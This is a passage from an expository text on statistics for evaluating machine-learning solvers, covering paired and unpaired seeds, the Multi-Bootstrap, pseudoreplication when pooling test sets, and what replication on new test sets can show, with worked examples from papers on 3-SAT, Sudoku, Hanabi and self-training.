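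The two transformers in the 3-SAT comparison differ only in their attention masks, so a seed could give both the same initial weights. Phua and colleagues do not say whether it did, but there is a hint in the p-values they report from paired t-tests on Blocks World, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. If we assume five seeds and two-sided tests, we can work out the spread of the paired differences. With five blocks, it is about 4.1 points, compared with 3.8 if the runs were unrelated. With seven blocks, it is about 1.7, compared with 3.9. Pairing appears to have helped a lot with seven blocks and not at all with five, but five pairs of runs are too few to tell whether the correlations really differ.

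Pairing on inference seeds can be just as unproductive. In *PISG*, Zhang, Zhou and Wang (2026) study diffusion solvers, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into scores for the parts of a solution. At each step, their method, PISG, makes a second prediction with the network's use of the graph structure weakened, and pushes the normal prediction away from it. They apply this to publicly released checkpoints without further training, so their seeds change the noise and the sampling but not the network.

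Zhang and colleagues tested four solvers on tours of four sizes, with and without PISG, using the same five seeds for both. They give the standard deviation of each method's scores and of the paired differences. If ρ is 0, the variance of the differences should equal the sum of the two separate variances. Across the 16 comparisons, the variance of the differences divided by that sum ranges from 0.3 to 1.9 and averages 1.00, so pairing by seed did not reduce the variance on average. A likely reason is that PISG changes the early steps, after which the same random numbers act on different partial solutions.

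### The Multi-Bootstrap

The calculations so far treat instances and seeds separately, but a claim about methods on a problem class has to allow for both. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. It starts from each method's table of outcomes for S seeds and N instances:

1. Draw S seeds at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw N instances in the same way.
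3. Average each method's outcomes over the drawn rows and columns, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 1,000 times.

The spread of the resampled differences around the original difference estimates the error in that difference. The p-value for testing whether B improves on A is the fraction of resamples in which B performs worse than A.

In the invented table from the first section, with three checkpoints per method and five instances, A leads by 20 points. If a draw picks seeds 1, 1 and 3 and instances 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, A's rows average 93 percent and B's 87 percent, a lead of 7 points. Another draw will give another lead. Each draw uses the same instances for both methods, so shared difficulty cancels as it does in a paired standard error.

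The treatment of seeds depends on the design of the experiment:

- **Paired seeds.** Each run of one method corresponds to a run of the other, for instance because both started from the same checkpoint. One draw of seeds serves both methods, as in the example, which preserves any correlation between them.
- **Unpaired seeds.** The runs have nothing in common, so each method gets its own draw. If B's draw had been 2, 2 and 3, its average would have been 33 percent and A's lead 60 points. This assumes zero correlation between the methods' seed errors. The estimated error is then too large if the true correlation is positive and too small if it is negative, which Sellam and colleagues consider unlikely.
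- **Fixed baseline.** Only one score exists for the baseline, such as human accuracy or the result of a single published checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the method with many seeds and reporting where the baseline falls. Such a comparison doesn't allow for the baseline's own variation between training runs.

In many comparisons of learned solvers, the baseline is fixed because researchers train their own network several times but download only one checkpoint of the competing method.

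Sellam and colleagues prove that the bootstrap distribution approaches the true distribution of the error as the numbers of seeds and instances grow together in a fixed proportion. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a handful of seeds, however many instances there are. The seeds and the instances must also be independent draws. The score must be an average over instances, as a solve rate is, and the outcomes must have finite variance, which zeros and ones always do. If each training run includes several fine-tuning runs, the method first averages over the fine-tuning runs and then resamples only the training runs.

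### Resampling one source or both

Sellam and colleagues used their bias experiment to show the effect of ignoring one source of variation. The test sentences came from templates about 60 occupations, so the researchers resampled whole occupations as the instances.

Further training on swapped pronouns lowered the average bias score from 0.423 to 0.261. With paired seeds, the p-value for this drop was 0.001.

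They then asked whether it would help to use the swapped text from the very start, and trained 25 new models that way. These had no link to the earlier checkpoints, so the comparison was unpaired. The average score fell from 0.256 to 0.192, a difference of −0.064. They ran the bootstrap in three ways:

| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
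| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

The average differences in the first two rows are slightly larger, at −0.070 and −0.067. Someone who resampled only the seeds would have reported strong evidence that training on swapped text from the start reduces bias. The 25 seeds support that conclusion for these 60 occupations, but the evidence that it holds for other occupations is weak.

The example goes slightly beyond the theorem, since a correlation coefficient isn't an average over occupations. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many such scores but have proved this only for averages.

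### Paired and crossed intervals on Sudoku

Hong and colleagues report both kinds of interval for networks that solve Sudoku. They fine-tuned a 50-million-parameter network in four ways. The first, which they call canonical, is the baseline. The second trains on the partly filled grids that occur while solving a puzzle. The third shows each puzzle in random rotations and reflections, and the fourth combines the second and third. They tested the networks on 500 held-out puzzles, each in eight orientations with 16 attempts per orientation.

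Most of their intervals resample only puzzles and keep the methods paired on each one. They label these intervals as conditional on the trained runs. Other intervals, which they call crossed, resample both puzzles and seeds. With three fine-tuning seeds per recipe, the combined recipe solved 46.5 percent of puzzles on average and the canonical recipe solved 42.8 percent. The crossed interval for this 3.7-point gain runs from 3.2 to 4.2 points.

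That corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.26 points. If each recipe had tried each puzzle in a separate set of 500 once, the standard error would have been about 3.1 points. Much of the reduction comes from sharing puzzles and repeating attempts. The seeds also added very little noise, since the three canonical scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 points and the combined recipe's scores had one of 0.05.

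All the runs started from the same pretrained network, which makes the small differences between seeds less surprising. Hong and colleagues point out that their repetitions are not independent pretraining runs. The crossed interval covers a new fine-tuning seed and new puzzles, but not a new pretrained network, which might respond differently to the recipes.

The distinction matters more for small effects. In a stricter comparison that matched the amount of hidden information and the number of training targets per puzzle, training on grids from the solving process gained 0.94 points at 50 million parameters, with an interval from 0.57 to 1.29. At 100 million parameters the gain was 0.32, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.68. These intervals come from resampling only the puzzles. Intervals that also covered new training runs would probably be wider, and the one at 100 million parameters already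 includes zero.

### The limits of five seeds

A bootstrap can only resample the runs that exist. Five seed differences can produce just 126 distinct resamples, because the order of the draws doesn't affect the average, and three can produce only 10. Increasing the number of repetitions from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the random error from resampling but adds no information about other seeds.

The usual percentile interval, which covers the middle 95 percent of the resampled averages, is also too narrow. The bootstrap treats the five differences as the whole population, so it divides their squared deviations by 5 where the standard formula divides by 4. This shrinks the standard error by a factor of √0.8. The percentile interval then extends about 1.96 of these smaller standard errors on each side. A t interval, which allows for the difficulty of estimating a standard deviation from five values,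 extends 2.78 of the full ones. The ratio of the widths is

1.96 × √0.8 / 2.78 = 0.63

If the differences follow a bell curve, an interval that narrow contains the true average only about 85 percent of the time. With Sellam and colleagues' 25 seeds, the ratio is 0.93 and the problem almost disappears.

Phua and colleagues publish percentile intervals of this kind for a separate set of models that they trained from scratch. They paired the runs by seed and resampled only the seeds, 10,000 times. Their tests also included graph colouring and a "blanket" version of SSA that hides the problem statement as well as the past steps. The last column widens each interval to the t interval's width, assuming five seeds:

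| Comparison | Average lead | Published interval | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA over causal, 3-SAT | 10.7 | 7.5 to 14.1 | 5.5 to 15.9 |
| SSA over causal, colouring | 17.0 | 12.9 to 21.6 | 10.1 to 23.9 |
| SSA over blanket, 3-SAT | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.3 | −5.4 to −0.4 |
| SSA over blanket, colouring | 3.4 | 0.0 to 7.5 | −2.5 to 9.3 |
| SSA over recent-history mask, 3-SAT | 17.9 | 8.3 to 35.0 | −3.2 to 39.0 |

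SSA's lead over the causal mask holds on both problems after the correction. The last row is harder to interpret because the recent-history mask's one unstable run widens both intervals and is inconsistent with the normal distribution that the t interval assumes. A list of the five differences would be more useful there than either interval.

These intervals don't apply to the main 3-SAT comparison, where the causal checkpoints varied much more. With the history kept, SSA leads by 12.4 points, and an unpaired t interval that allows for unequal spreads runs from −1.4 to 26.2. Even a perfect correlation between paired runs would only narrow it to between 0.9 and 23.9, so on five seeds that lead is plausible but not firmly established. With the history discarded, SSA leads by 88.6 points, and the same kind of interval extends only about 3 points each way.

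Rank tests don't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, but they can't give a very small p-value with only a few seeds. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders the differences by size and compares the ranks of the positive ones with those of the negative ones. If the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so five differences have 2⁵, or 32, equally likely patterns of signs. Only one of these patterns has all five differences favoring a given method, so an exact one-sided test can't give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.031, and a two-sided test can't go below 0.0625. The p-value is the same whether a method leads by 88 points on every seed or by a tenth of a point on every seed.

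### From five seeds to twenty

Zhang and colleagues reached this limit. Besides the 16 comparisons on tours, they made six on finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two. PISG improved the average in all 22 comparisons. In 16 of the 22, it won on all five seeds, and each of those had the minimum p-value of 0.031.

None of the 22 results could have remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0023. A one-sided signed-rank test needs at least nine seeds to produce a p-value that low. Zhang and colleagues state that their p-values are uncorrected and rely on the consistency of the gains across solvers and problems.

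They then extended the six inconclusive comparisons to 20 seeds:

| Solver and problem | Wins, 5 seeds | p, 5 seeds | Wins, 20 seeds | p, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T, 1,000 stops | 4 | 0.219 | 17 | 0.003 |
| StruDiCO, 50 stops | 3 | 0.219 | 13 | 0.062 |
| StruDiCO, 100 stops | 4 | 0.312 | 17 | 0.001 |
| StruDiCO, 500 stops | 3 | 0.406 | 14 | 0.012 |
| StruDiCO, sparse graphs | 4 | 0.156 | 16 | 0.005 |
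| StruDiCO, dense graphs | 2 | 0.406 | 9 | 0.530 |

Four of the six became significant and remained so after a correction for six tests. On dense graphs, the small average gain disappeared. The five-seed results had therefore been inconclusive because some effects were real but small and another was probably absent.

The 20 seeds include the original five, so the second round isn't an independent replication. Testing the 15 new seeds on their own would have avoided this. Retesting only the comparisons that fail the first round also raises the risk of a false positive. For a method with no effect, the chance of passing either round could be as high as about 8 percent, the sum of 3.1 percent for the first and 5 percent for the second.

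Since these are all inference seeds, the 20 runs estimate PISG's average effect on particular released checkpoints and a fixed set of test problems. For StruDiCO on 100-stop tours, they were enough to detect a reduction of only 0.025 percentage points in the optimality gap. Retraining StruDiCO might change PISG's effect by more than that.

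## What pooling runs across test sets does to the evidence

Testing a finished network on new instances takes far less compute than training another network, so researchers who doubt a result often add test sets. This reduces the error from the choice of instances, but it also multiplies the number of scores without adding trained networks, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Ten checkpoints on three more test sets

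Phua and colleagues took the ten checkpoints from their main 3-SAT comparison, five per mask, and tested them on formulas from instance seeds 100, 200 and 300. Each seed produced 200 formulas of the same kind as before. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the checkpoints' solve rates, in percent:

| Mask and protocol | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Seed 300 | Pooled (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
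| SSA, history kept | 35.4 ± 2.7 | 34.4 ± 1.6 | 37.9 ± 2.9 | 35.9 ± 2.7 |
| Causal, history kept | 19.8 ± 13.7 | 22.2 ± 14.5 | 23.1 ± 14.8 | 21.7 ± 13.3 |
| SSA, history discarded | 90.9 ± 2.4 | 94.1 ± 2.2 | 91.6 ± 2.5 | 92.2 ± 2.6 |
| Causal, history discarded | 3.6 ± 1.1 | 4.4 ± 1.2 | 4.8 ± 1.3 | 4.3 ± 1.2 |

The fifteen runs in each row are five checkpoints tested three times each, which gives 3,000 individual outcomes.

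Phua and colleagues conclude that SSA's advantage with the history discarded does not depend on which formulas the generator drew. The table supports this, with a lead of 88.6 points on the original test set and 87.3, 89.7 and 86.8 points on the new ones. With the history kept, both methods did better on all three new sets than on the original, and they infer that seed 42 had produced slightly harder formulas. SSA's lead on the new sets is then 15.6, 12.2 and 14.8 points, an average of 14.2.

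Pooling the three sets gives 600 instances instead of 200, but there are still five trained networks per method. The instance and interaction terms of the variance fall to a third of their previous size, while the model term stays at V_model/5.

### Three ways to count the same data

The standard error of the 14.2-point lead depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose first that all 3,000 outcomes per method are independent. Then

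SE = √(0.359 × 0.641/3000 + 0.217 × 0.783/3000) = 1.2 points

Counting the fifteen runs instead, and using the pooled standard deviations, gives

SE = √(2.7²/15 + 13.3²/15) = 3.5 points

The third way is to average each checkpoint's three solve rates before doing anything else, which leaves five numbers per method. The published table doesn't include those averages, so their spread has to be estimated. If the causal checkpoints were equally good, the choice of 200 formulas could produce a standard deviation of at most 3.0 points between them. The observed values are 13.7 to 14.8. About 96 percent of the variance must therefore come from lasting differences between the networks, and a network that is bad at this kind of formula will be bad at it on all three sets. Removing the sampling part, and adding back the third of it that remains after averaging over three sets, gives a standard deviation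 of about 14.1 points for the five averages. For SSA the corresponding figure is at most 2.5 points. Hence

SE = √(14.1²/5 + 2.5²/5) = 6.4 points

The table shows all three counts for both protocols. The intervals for runs and checkpoints are t intervals that allow for unequal spreads.

| One observation is | Number per method | History kept: SE | 95% interval | History discarded: SE | 95% interval |
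|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | 3,000 | 1.2 | 11.9 to 16.5 | 0.6 | 86.7 to 89.1 |
| A run | 15 | 3.5 | 6.7 to 21.7 | 0.7 | 86.4 to 89.4 |
| A checkpoint | 5 | 6.4 | −3 to 32 | 1.2 | 85.0 to 90.8 |

The first row would be right if every outcome came from a newly trained network attempting a new formula. The second would be roughly right if Phua and colleagues had trained five new networks per method for each test set. They trained five per method in total, so the third row is the right one for a claim about the two training recipes.

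With the history kept, that interval includes zero. SSA may still be better, but its repeated lead across test sets adds little evidence, because the same ten networks produced it each time. Tripling the number of formulas barely reduced the standard error, which would have been about 6.5 points on a single new test set and would still be 6.3 with unlimited formulas. If the runs were paired by training seed and perfectly correlated, the lower limit would rise only to about zero.

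Without the history, the choice of unit hardly matters. Even in the worst case (last row), where every checkpoint keeps its exact position relative to the others on all three sets, the lead is at least 85 points.

### What the pooled deviation leaves out

The 13.3 in the table may look like a measure of how much the fifteen causal runs vary, and therefore like enough information for a standard error. It isn't, because it would be the same whether or not the same checkpoints failed each time. The pooled variance depends only on the three standard deviations s and on the distance d of each set's mean from the overall mean:

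pooled variance = [4(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²) + 5(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²)] / 14

For the causal checkpoints this gives a standard deviation of 13.4, which matches the published figure allowing for rounding. Nothing in the formula identifies which checkpoint got which score. In the following invented example, five checkpoints get the same five solve rates on every test set, but in one case they keep their places and in the other they swap:

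| Checkpoint | Places kept: sets 1, 2, 3 | Average | Places swapped: sets 1, 2, 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4, 36, 21 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 10, 21, 34 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 21, 21, 21 | 21.0 | 21, 4, 36 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 34, 34, 34 | 34.0 | 34, 10, 10 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 36, 36, 36 | 36.0 | 36, 34, 4 | 24.7 |

Pooling the fifteen runs gives 21.0 ± 13.1 in both cases, and dividing 13.1 by √15 gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The standard error computed from the five averages is 6.3 points when the places are kept and 1.1 when they are swapped, so the fifteen-run figure is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The causal checkpoints must resemble the first case, because swaps on that scale would require far more sampling noise than 200 formulas can produce.

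The pooled 13.3 is also smaller than the standard deviation on any of the three sets. This is because of the divisor, not the networks. Each set of five scores has four independent deviations from its mean, which makes twelve in all, but the pooled calculation divides by fourteen.

### Pseudoreplication

Counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent units is called pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) introduced the term and illustrated it with a study of how fast maple leaves rot in a lake. To compare depths of one metre and ten metres, a researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A month later the two groups differ significantly. The test is valid as a comparison of the two spots, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To compare depths, the researcher has to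 spread the bags over several spots at each depth. In a comparison of learned solvers, the depth corresponds to the method, the spot to the checkpoint and the bag to the test instance.

Hurlbert defines the error as a mismatch between the design of an experiment and its analysis. Eight bags at one spot are a good way to measure that spot. He adds that researchers can correct a faulty analysis by reanalysing the data, but a faulty design requires them to repeat the experiment. Using three extra test sets is a sound design, and anyone with the individual solve rates could analyse the results correctly.

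Hurlbert examined 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27 percent of them, or 48 percent of those that used statistical tests. It was most common where replication was hardest, affecting half the studies of small mammals but only a tenth of those on freshwater plankton. Training runs take the most compute in a solver experiment, so researchers face a similar temptation to pseudoreplicate.

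Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, lists three types, and each has a counterpart in machine learning:

- **Simple.** There is one experimental unit per treatment. An example is a significance test between two checkpoints, one from each method, that a researcher reads as a test of the methods.
- **Temporal.** Measurements of one unit at different times count as separate units, as when a researcher treats several saves from one training run as several runs.
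- **Sacrificial.** The experiment has real replicates, but the analysis merges their measurements and so throws away the information about how the replicates differ. Computing a standard error from the fifteen runs would be an error of this type.

Phua and colleagues don't make that last mistake, since they report only a mean and a standard deviation and run no test on the pooled scores. But a reader who sees "15 runs" beside a ± figure could easily divide that figure by √15 to get a standard error.

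Pooling this way can enormously inflate the number of observations. The 2026 guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the example of a simulated network that carries a million data packets in one run. If the packets share one seed and one network layout, they do not count as a million replications of the experiment, according to the guide.

An analysis planned in advance can still contain the error. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) compares two settings of a penalty for classifiers, and its planned test used 90 pairs of scores. These included two readings of each training run, which differed only in how the best version of the network was selected. The paper estimates that treating the pairs as independent overstates the effective sample size about tenfold. The average difference was significant when the unit of analysis was the pair, but not when it was the group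 that the pairs came from. The paper keeps the faulty test as an illustration and warns against using it as evidence.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a memory that AI agents write for themselves, reports a result of this kind that additional seeds overturned. In fifteen runs with only three seeds, the errors became locked in seven times, close to an even split. Runs with the same seed tended to end alike, and the paper estimates that the fifteen runs were worth about four independent observations. In 220 more runs with 44 new seeds, the errors became locked in on 173 (79 percent), so the even split had been an accident of the first three seeds.

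The same calculation applies to the causal checkpoints. With m = 3 test sets and a correlation of r = 0.96 between them, the factor 1 + (m − 1)r, used earlier for families of instances, is about 2.9, so the fifteen runs provide about as much evidence as five independent runs.

### Analysing repeated tests correctly

The simplest remedy is to reduce each training run to one number and compute all statistics from those numbers. When every checkpoint attempts the same instances, the method's average stays the same, because the mean of the five checkpoint averages equals the mean of all 3,000 outcomes. Only the standard error changes. The unit of analysis is whatever received the treatment, which is the training run in a comparison of training recipes.

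The Multi-Bootstrap can also cover new instances, though with five checkpoints its interval is still somewhat too narrow. Each time it draws a checkpoint, it must include that checkpoint's results from all three test sets. Drawing the fifteen runs individually would again treat them as separate networks.

A third option is a mixed-effects model, which is useful when some results are missing or runs have different numbers of measurements. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* fits such models to individual scores and compares a model that has a term for the method with one that doesn't. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) measures the same training runs at many points and defines the unit of replication as "a training run from one initialization seed". When it fits a curve to repeated measurements, it either gives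 each run its own random offset or clusters the standard errors by run.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. It warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent. Five checkpoints give only five clusters, so a t interval on the five checkpoint averages is safer.

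Whatever analysis it uses, a paper can report every checkpoint's score on every test set, which for Phua and colleagues would be 30 numbers per protocol. Readers could then see whether one or two causal networks had failed or the scores of all five were spread out evenly, and they wouldn't have to infer the correlation between test sets.

### When pooling is sound

Pooling test sets is correct if the claim concerns particular networks, such as whether these five SSA checkpoints solve more formulas on average than these five causal ones. The networks are then fixed, and only the formulas vary. Even with only three test sets, the average of the three leads (15.6, 12.2 and 14.8 points) has a standard error of 1.0 and a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 19 points. These SSA networks are clearly ahead of the causal ones on this class of formulas, but it remains uncertain whether ten newly trained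 networks would show the same lead.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, pooled repeated tests of one fixed model and checked that pooling was justified. They studied methods for training a language model on its own answers, starting from Qwen3-8B. Each experiment began by testing the model before this training, so they had eleven separate evaluations of it on 60 competition problems, with 128 answers per problem in each. Pooling these gave 1,408 answers per problem.

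The evaluations ran at different times on a hosted service, where conditions could have shifted all the answers in one evaluation together. Xu and colleagues therefore compared the variation between evaluations with the variation expected from independent answers. The ratio was 0.966, where 1 means no extra variation, and the design effect was 1.000, so all 1,408 answers could count as independent draws for that model.

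Xu and colleagues used eleven evaluations to estimate how often an unchanged model appears to improve. Of the problems with no correct answers in one evaluation, they measured the share that had at least two in another. The rate across all 110 ordered pairs of evaluations was 5.8 percent, though one pair gave 0 of 25 problems and on its own would have suggested that such false improvements never happen. The pairs are not independent, since each evaluation appears in 20 of them. The researchers therefore repeated the estimate with every possible subset of the evaluations. Subsets of four, which contain 12 pairs, gave rates from 2.2 to 9.8 percent. It took nine evaluations for every subset to come within 2 percentage points of the full estimate.

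### Test sets of different sizes or kinds

The three extra 3-SAT sets have the same size and come from the same generator, so their pooled average estimates the same solve rate as each set alone. Pooling sets that differ in size or kind changes the quantity being estimated. If the sets differ in size, a plain average over instances gives the largest set the most weight. If they differ in kind, the average describes a mixture whose proportions may reflect only how many instances were available.

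Pooling is most misleading when two methods are tested on different mixtures of easy and hard instances. Suppose method A solves 90 percent of easy instances and 30 percent of hard ones, while method B, which is worse on both, solves 85 and 25 percent. If A attempted 200 easy and 600 hard instances and B attempted 600 easy and 200 hard, the pooled solve rates are 45 percent for A and 70 percent for B. Comparing the methods separately on each kind of instance avoids this reversal, as does giving each kind the same weight for both methods.

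Pooling dissimilar test sets also changes what the standard deviation means. In the 3-SAT results with the history kept, differences between the means of the three test sets account for 31 percent of SSA's pooled variance, but only 1 percent of the causal mask's. The two ± figures in the last column therefore measure different things. Adding the original test set would raise SSA's pooled standard deviation from 2.7 to 4.0 points because that set's formulas are harder, not because training was less consistent. The checkpoints differed by only 1.9 points on that set. *Minimal Superior Penalties* warns of the same effect in its 90 pairs, which mix conditions with very different starting scores.

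### Matching the problems before comparing seeds

Xu and colleagues compared two kinds of self-training using unequal test sets. In one, called STaR, the model trains on its own solutions that reach the known correct answer. In the other, it trains on solutions that agree with the majority of its own answers. For each trained model, they counted the problems it had learned to solve and the problems it could no longer solve. The ratio of losses to gains is above 1 if the model could solve fewer problems after training than before.

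They ran training seed 0 on 1,163 problems, but seeds 1 and 2 on only 175 of those. A direct comparison between seeds would have mixed the effect of the seed with the effect of the problems. Before comparing, they cut the seed 0 results down to the same 175 problems, which required no new tests:

| Training seed | STaR: gained, lost | Ratio | Majority vote: gained, lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
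| 0 | 27, 19 | 0.70 | 20, 11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 23, 17 | 0.74 | 19, 29 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 22, 10 | 0.45 | 18, 24 | 1.33 |

Majority voting did better with seed 0, and STaR did better with the other two seeds. On all 1,163 problems, the seed 0 ratios were 0.71 and 0.61, so the change of problems contributed little to the reversal.

Merging the counts from seeds 1 and 2 and applying a standard test gives a p-value of 0.0076. Xu and colleagues mention this result but do not rely on it, because the test treats 162 changed problems as independent when they come from two training runs per method. Their caution is justified, since the p-value is about 0.24 when each training run counts once and the test compares the share of changes that were losses across all three seeds.

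Xu and colleagues conclude that a bootstrap interval from a single seed understates the uncertainty by roughly a factor of three. For majority voting with seed 0, resampling the full set of problems gave an interval from 0.46 to 0.79 for the ratio, while the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across the three seeds.

For one larger difference, they tested each seed separately and combined the p-values. On 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, training on a stronger model's solutions significantly improved results on 8 to 11, depending on the seed. Training on the model's own solutions improved results on at most two. A small combined p-value only rules out that none of the compared networks differ, so it doesn't directly measure how a new seed would behave. The better reason to expect the result to hold for a new seed is that even the worst run trained on the stronger model's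 solutions did far better than the best self-trained run.

### Twenty-five combinations of ten networks

Repeated use of the same networks is harder to notice when the networks work in pairs. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied Hanabi, a card game in which partners give each other limited hints. They measured a "convention gap", or how much less often a player's cards fail than the hints' literal content would predict. A positive gap suggests the partners read more into a hint than its literal meaning.

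The agents came from five successive levels of training, with five separately trained networks per level. To compare two levels, Fukushima and Puphal paired each network from one with each network from the other, giving 25 combinations that each played 200 games. For each combination, they subtracted the lower-level agent's convention gap from the higher-level agent's, and they computed a t interval over the 25 differences. They warn that the combinations "are not independent replications" and that the interval may be too narrow.

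The crossed model shows by how much. Let V_low and V_high be the variances due to the networks on each side, and V_rest the variance specific to a combination, including chance in the games. The variance of the average is

V_low/5 + V_high/5 + V_rest/25

The t interval in effect divides all of the variance by 25. Levels 2 and 4 differed by an average of 0.70 percentage points, with a published interval from 0.26 to 1.14. Fukushima and Puphal estimate that 52 percent of the variance between combinations was not due to chance in the games. If that share came entirely from lasting differences between the networks, the true standard error would be about 1.9 times as large. With a t multiplier suited to five networks, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.8. The small advantage for the higher level is therefore uncertain, and Fukushima and Puphal say only that it may exist. They also note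 that the lower-level agent always moved first, which could explain the difference. Levels 1 and 5 differed by 7.77 points, and the same correction widens that interval only to about 6.6 to 8.9.

The five networks per level also matter for the paper's main comparison, between agents and people. The paper's headline convention gap for level 5 is 21.68 points, with an interval from 21.34 to 22.02 that comes from resampling the games of a single trained network. Across all five networks, the mean is 21.11 and the standard deviation is 1.53, which gives a t interval from 19.2 to 23.0, more than five times as wide. Human players had a gap of 26.16 points, with an interval from 24.05 to 28.28, so their gap remains larger than level 5's when the trained network is the unit of analysis.

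## What new test sets and other distributions can establish

When researchers test a method again on other instances, they often report that its advantage survives. That can mean any of three things:

- **Same sign.** The method that led before leads again.
- **Clear of zero.** The 95 percent interval for the new lead lies entirely above zero.
- **Same size.** The new lead is as close to the old one as sampling error predicts.

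Checking for the same size requires a standard error for the difference between the two leads. If d₁ and d₂ are independent estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂, their variances add:

SE(d₁ − d₂) = √(s₁² + s₂²)

The leads are compatible if they differ by less than about 1.96 times this amount.

A result can meet one criterion and miss another. Suppose a method leads by 6 points on 200 instances and by only 2 points on 200 new ones, with a standard error of 2.8 points for each lead. The sign is the same, but the new 95% interval, from −3.5 to 7.5, includes zero. The two leads are still compatible, because their difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 4. If each test set had 10,000 instances and the leads were the same, each standard error would be about 0.4. The interval for the new lead would then exclude zero, but the two leads would no longer be compatible, because the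 4-point drop would be about seven times its standard error.

If two methods are equally good, a new test set will favor the same one as before half the time, so a repeated sign alone is weak evidence of a real difference. Requiring the new interval to lie above zero is strict when the test set is small. If the true lead is exactly 6 points, a new set of 200 instances will meet that requirement only 57 percent of the time. The new lead can also fall outside the first interval when the true lead hasn't changed. With two test sets of equal size, this happens about 17 percent of the time, because the interval allows for the error in only one of the two estimates.

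The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If the same checkpoints are used for both tests, chance effects of training shift both leads alike and cancel in the difference. The standard errors should then cover only the choice of instances, since including the variance between training runs would make almost any two leads look compatible. With the history kept, SSA led the causal mask by 12.4 points on the original 3-SAT formulas and by an average of 14.2 on the three later sets. For these ten networks, the standard error of the change is about 2 points, so the lead did not change detectably.

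### Why a selected lead shrinks

A lead tends to shrink on new data if researchers used the first test set to choose the method or the checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be 3.1 points too high on average. Retesting that checkpoint on new instances from the same generator removes this bias.

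If the checkpoints do differ, part of the winner's margin is real. With a standard deviation τ for true quality and σ for the error, and bell curves for both, the share of the margin that remains on a fresh test set is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For Jordan's 64-epoch image classifiers, this share is about 5 percent. For the causal 3-SAT checkpoints with the history kept, it is about 95 percent, because they differ so much that test noise hardly affects which one looks best. The same reasoning applies whenever someone uses test scores to choose learning rates, network designs or when to stop training.

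Selection can also happen after the experiment, if researchers publish only significant results. Suppose the true lead is 3 points and the standard error is 2.8. Only leads above about 5.5 points are significant, and those average 7.0. Researchers who repeat the published comparisons will then find an average lead of 3 points, less than half the published average, even though the method works as well as before.

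To avoid this, researchers can make every choice on separate validation instances and use the test set once.

### A new instance seed

The easiest check is to change the instance seed and run the same checkpoints on a fresh test set. If the lead is again clearly above zero, it probably did not come from a lucky draw of instances or from choices fitted to the first set. If the lead disappears, either of those could be the reason, or the fresh set may be too small to show a real lead. If nobody used the first test set to make choices, a second set gives about the same information as enlarging the first.

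As with the pooled 3-SAT runs, re-testing old checkpoints does not measure how much results vary with the training seed, so a claim about the method also needs new training runs.

Instances drawn with a new seed also share any quirk of the generator. Phua and colleagues' main formulas come from a generator that builds each formula around a hidden solution. A common way to do this is to draw clauses at random and reject those that the hidden solution violates. The solution satisfies seven of the eight ways to negate the three variables in a clause, and across those seven, each term is true four times and false three times. Whether a variable appears more often plain or negated therefore hints at its hidden value. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, a variable appears about 12 times, and the more frequent form indicates the right value about 69 percent of the time. If one method learned to use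 such a hint and the other did not, its lead would reappear with every instance seed.

### A rebuilt test set

A stricter check is to compare the solvers on a new test set, built independently to the same description as the first. If one solver still leads, its lead can't depend on networks having seen the original test items in training, or on errors peculiar to the original set. It can still depend on luck in training if the checkpoints are the same. A drop in scores is harder to interpret, because the new set may be more difficult.

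In 2019 Recht and three colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Published classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the old test set, but their order hardly changed. The newest classifiers kept their advantage, which they should have lost if researchers had mainly been fitting their designs to the old test images.

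In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to how the new test set was built. Its collectors had tried to match the difficulty of the old photographs by using people's judgements of whether each photograph fitted its label. With only a few judgements per photograph, some unclear ones got high marks by luck, so the selected photographs were less clear on average than their marks suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

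A similar dispute followed *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on altered questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school arithmetic problems that many models had probably been trained on. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. The study compares two test sets instead of two methods, but it raises the same question of how large a change sampling can produce.

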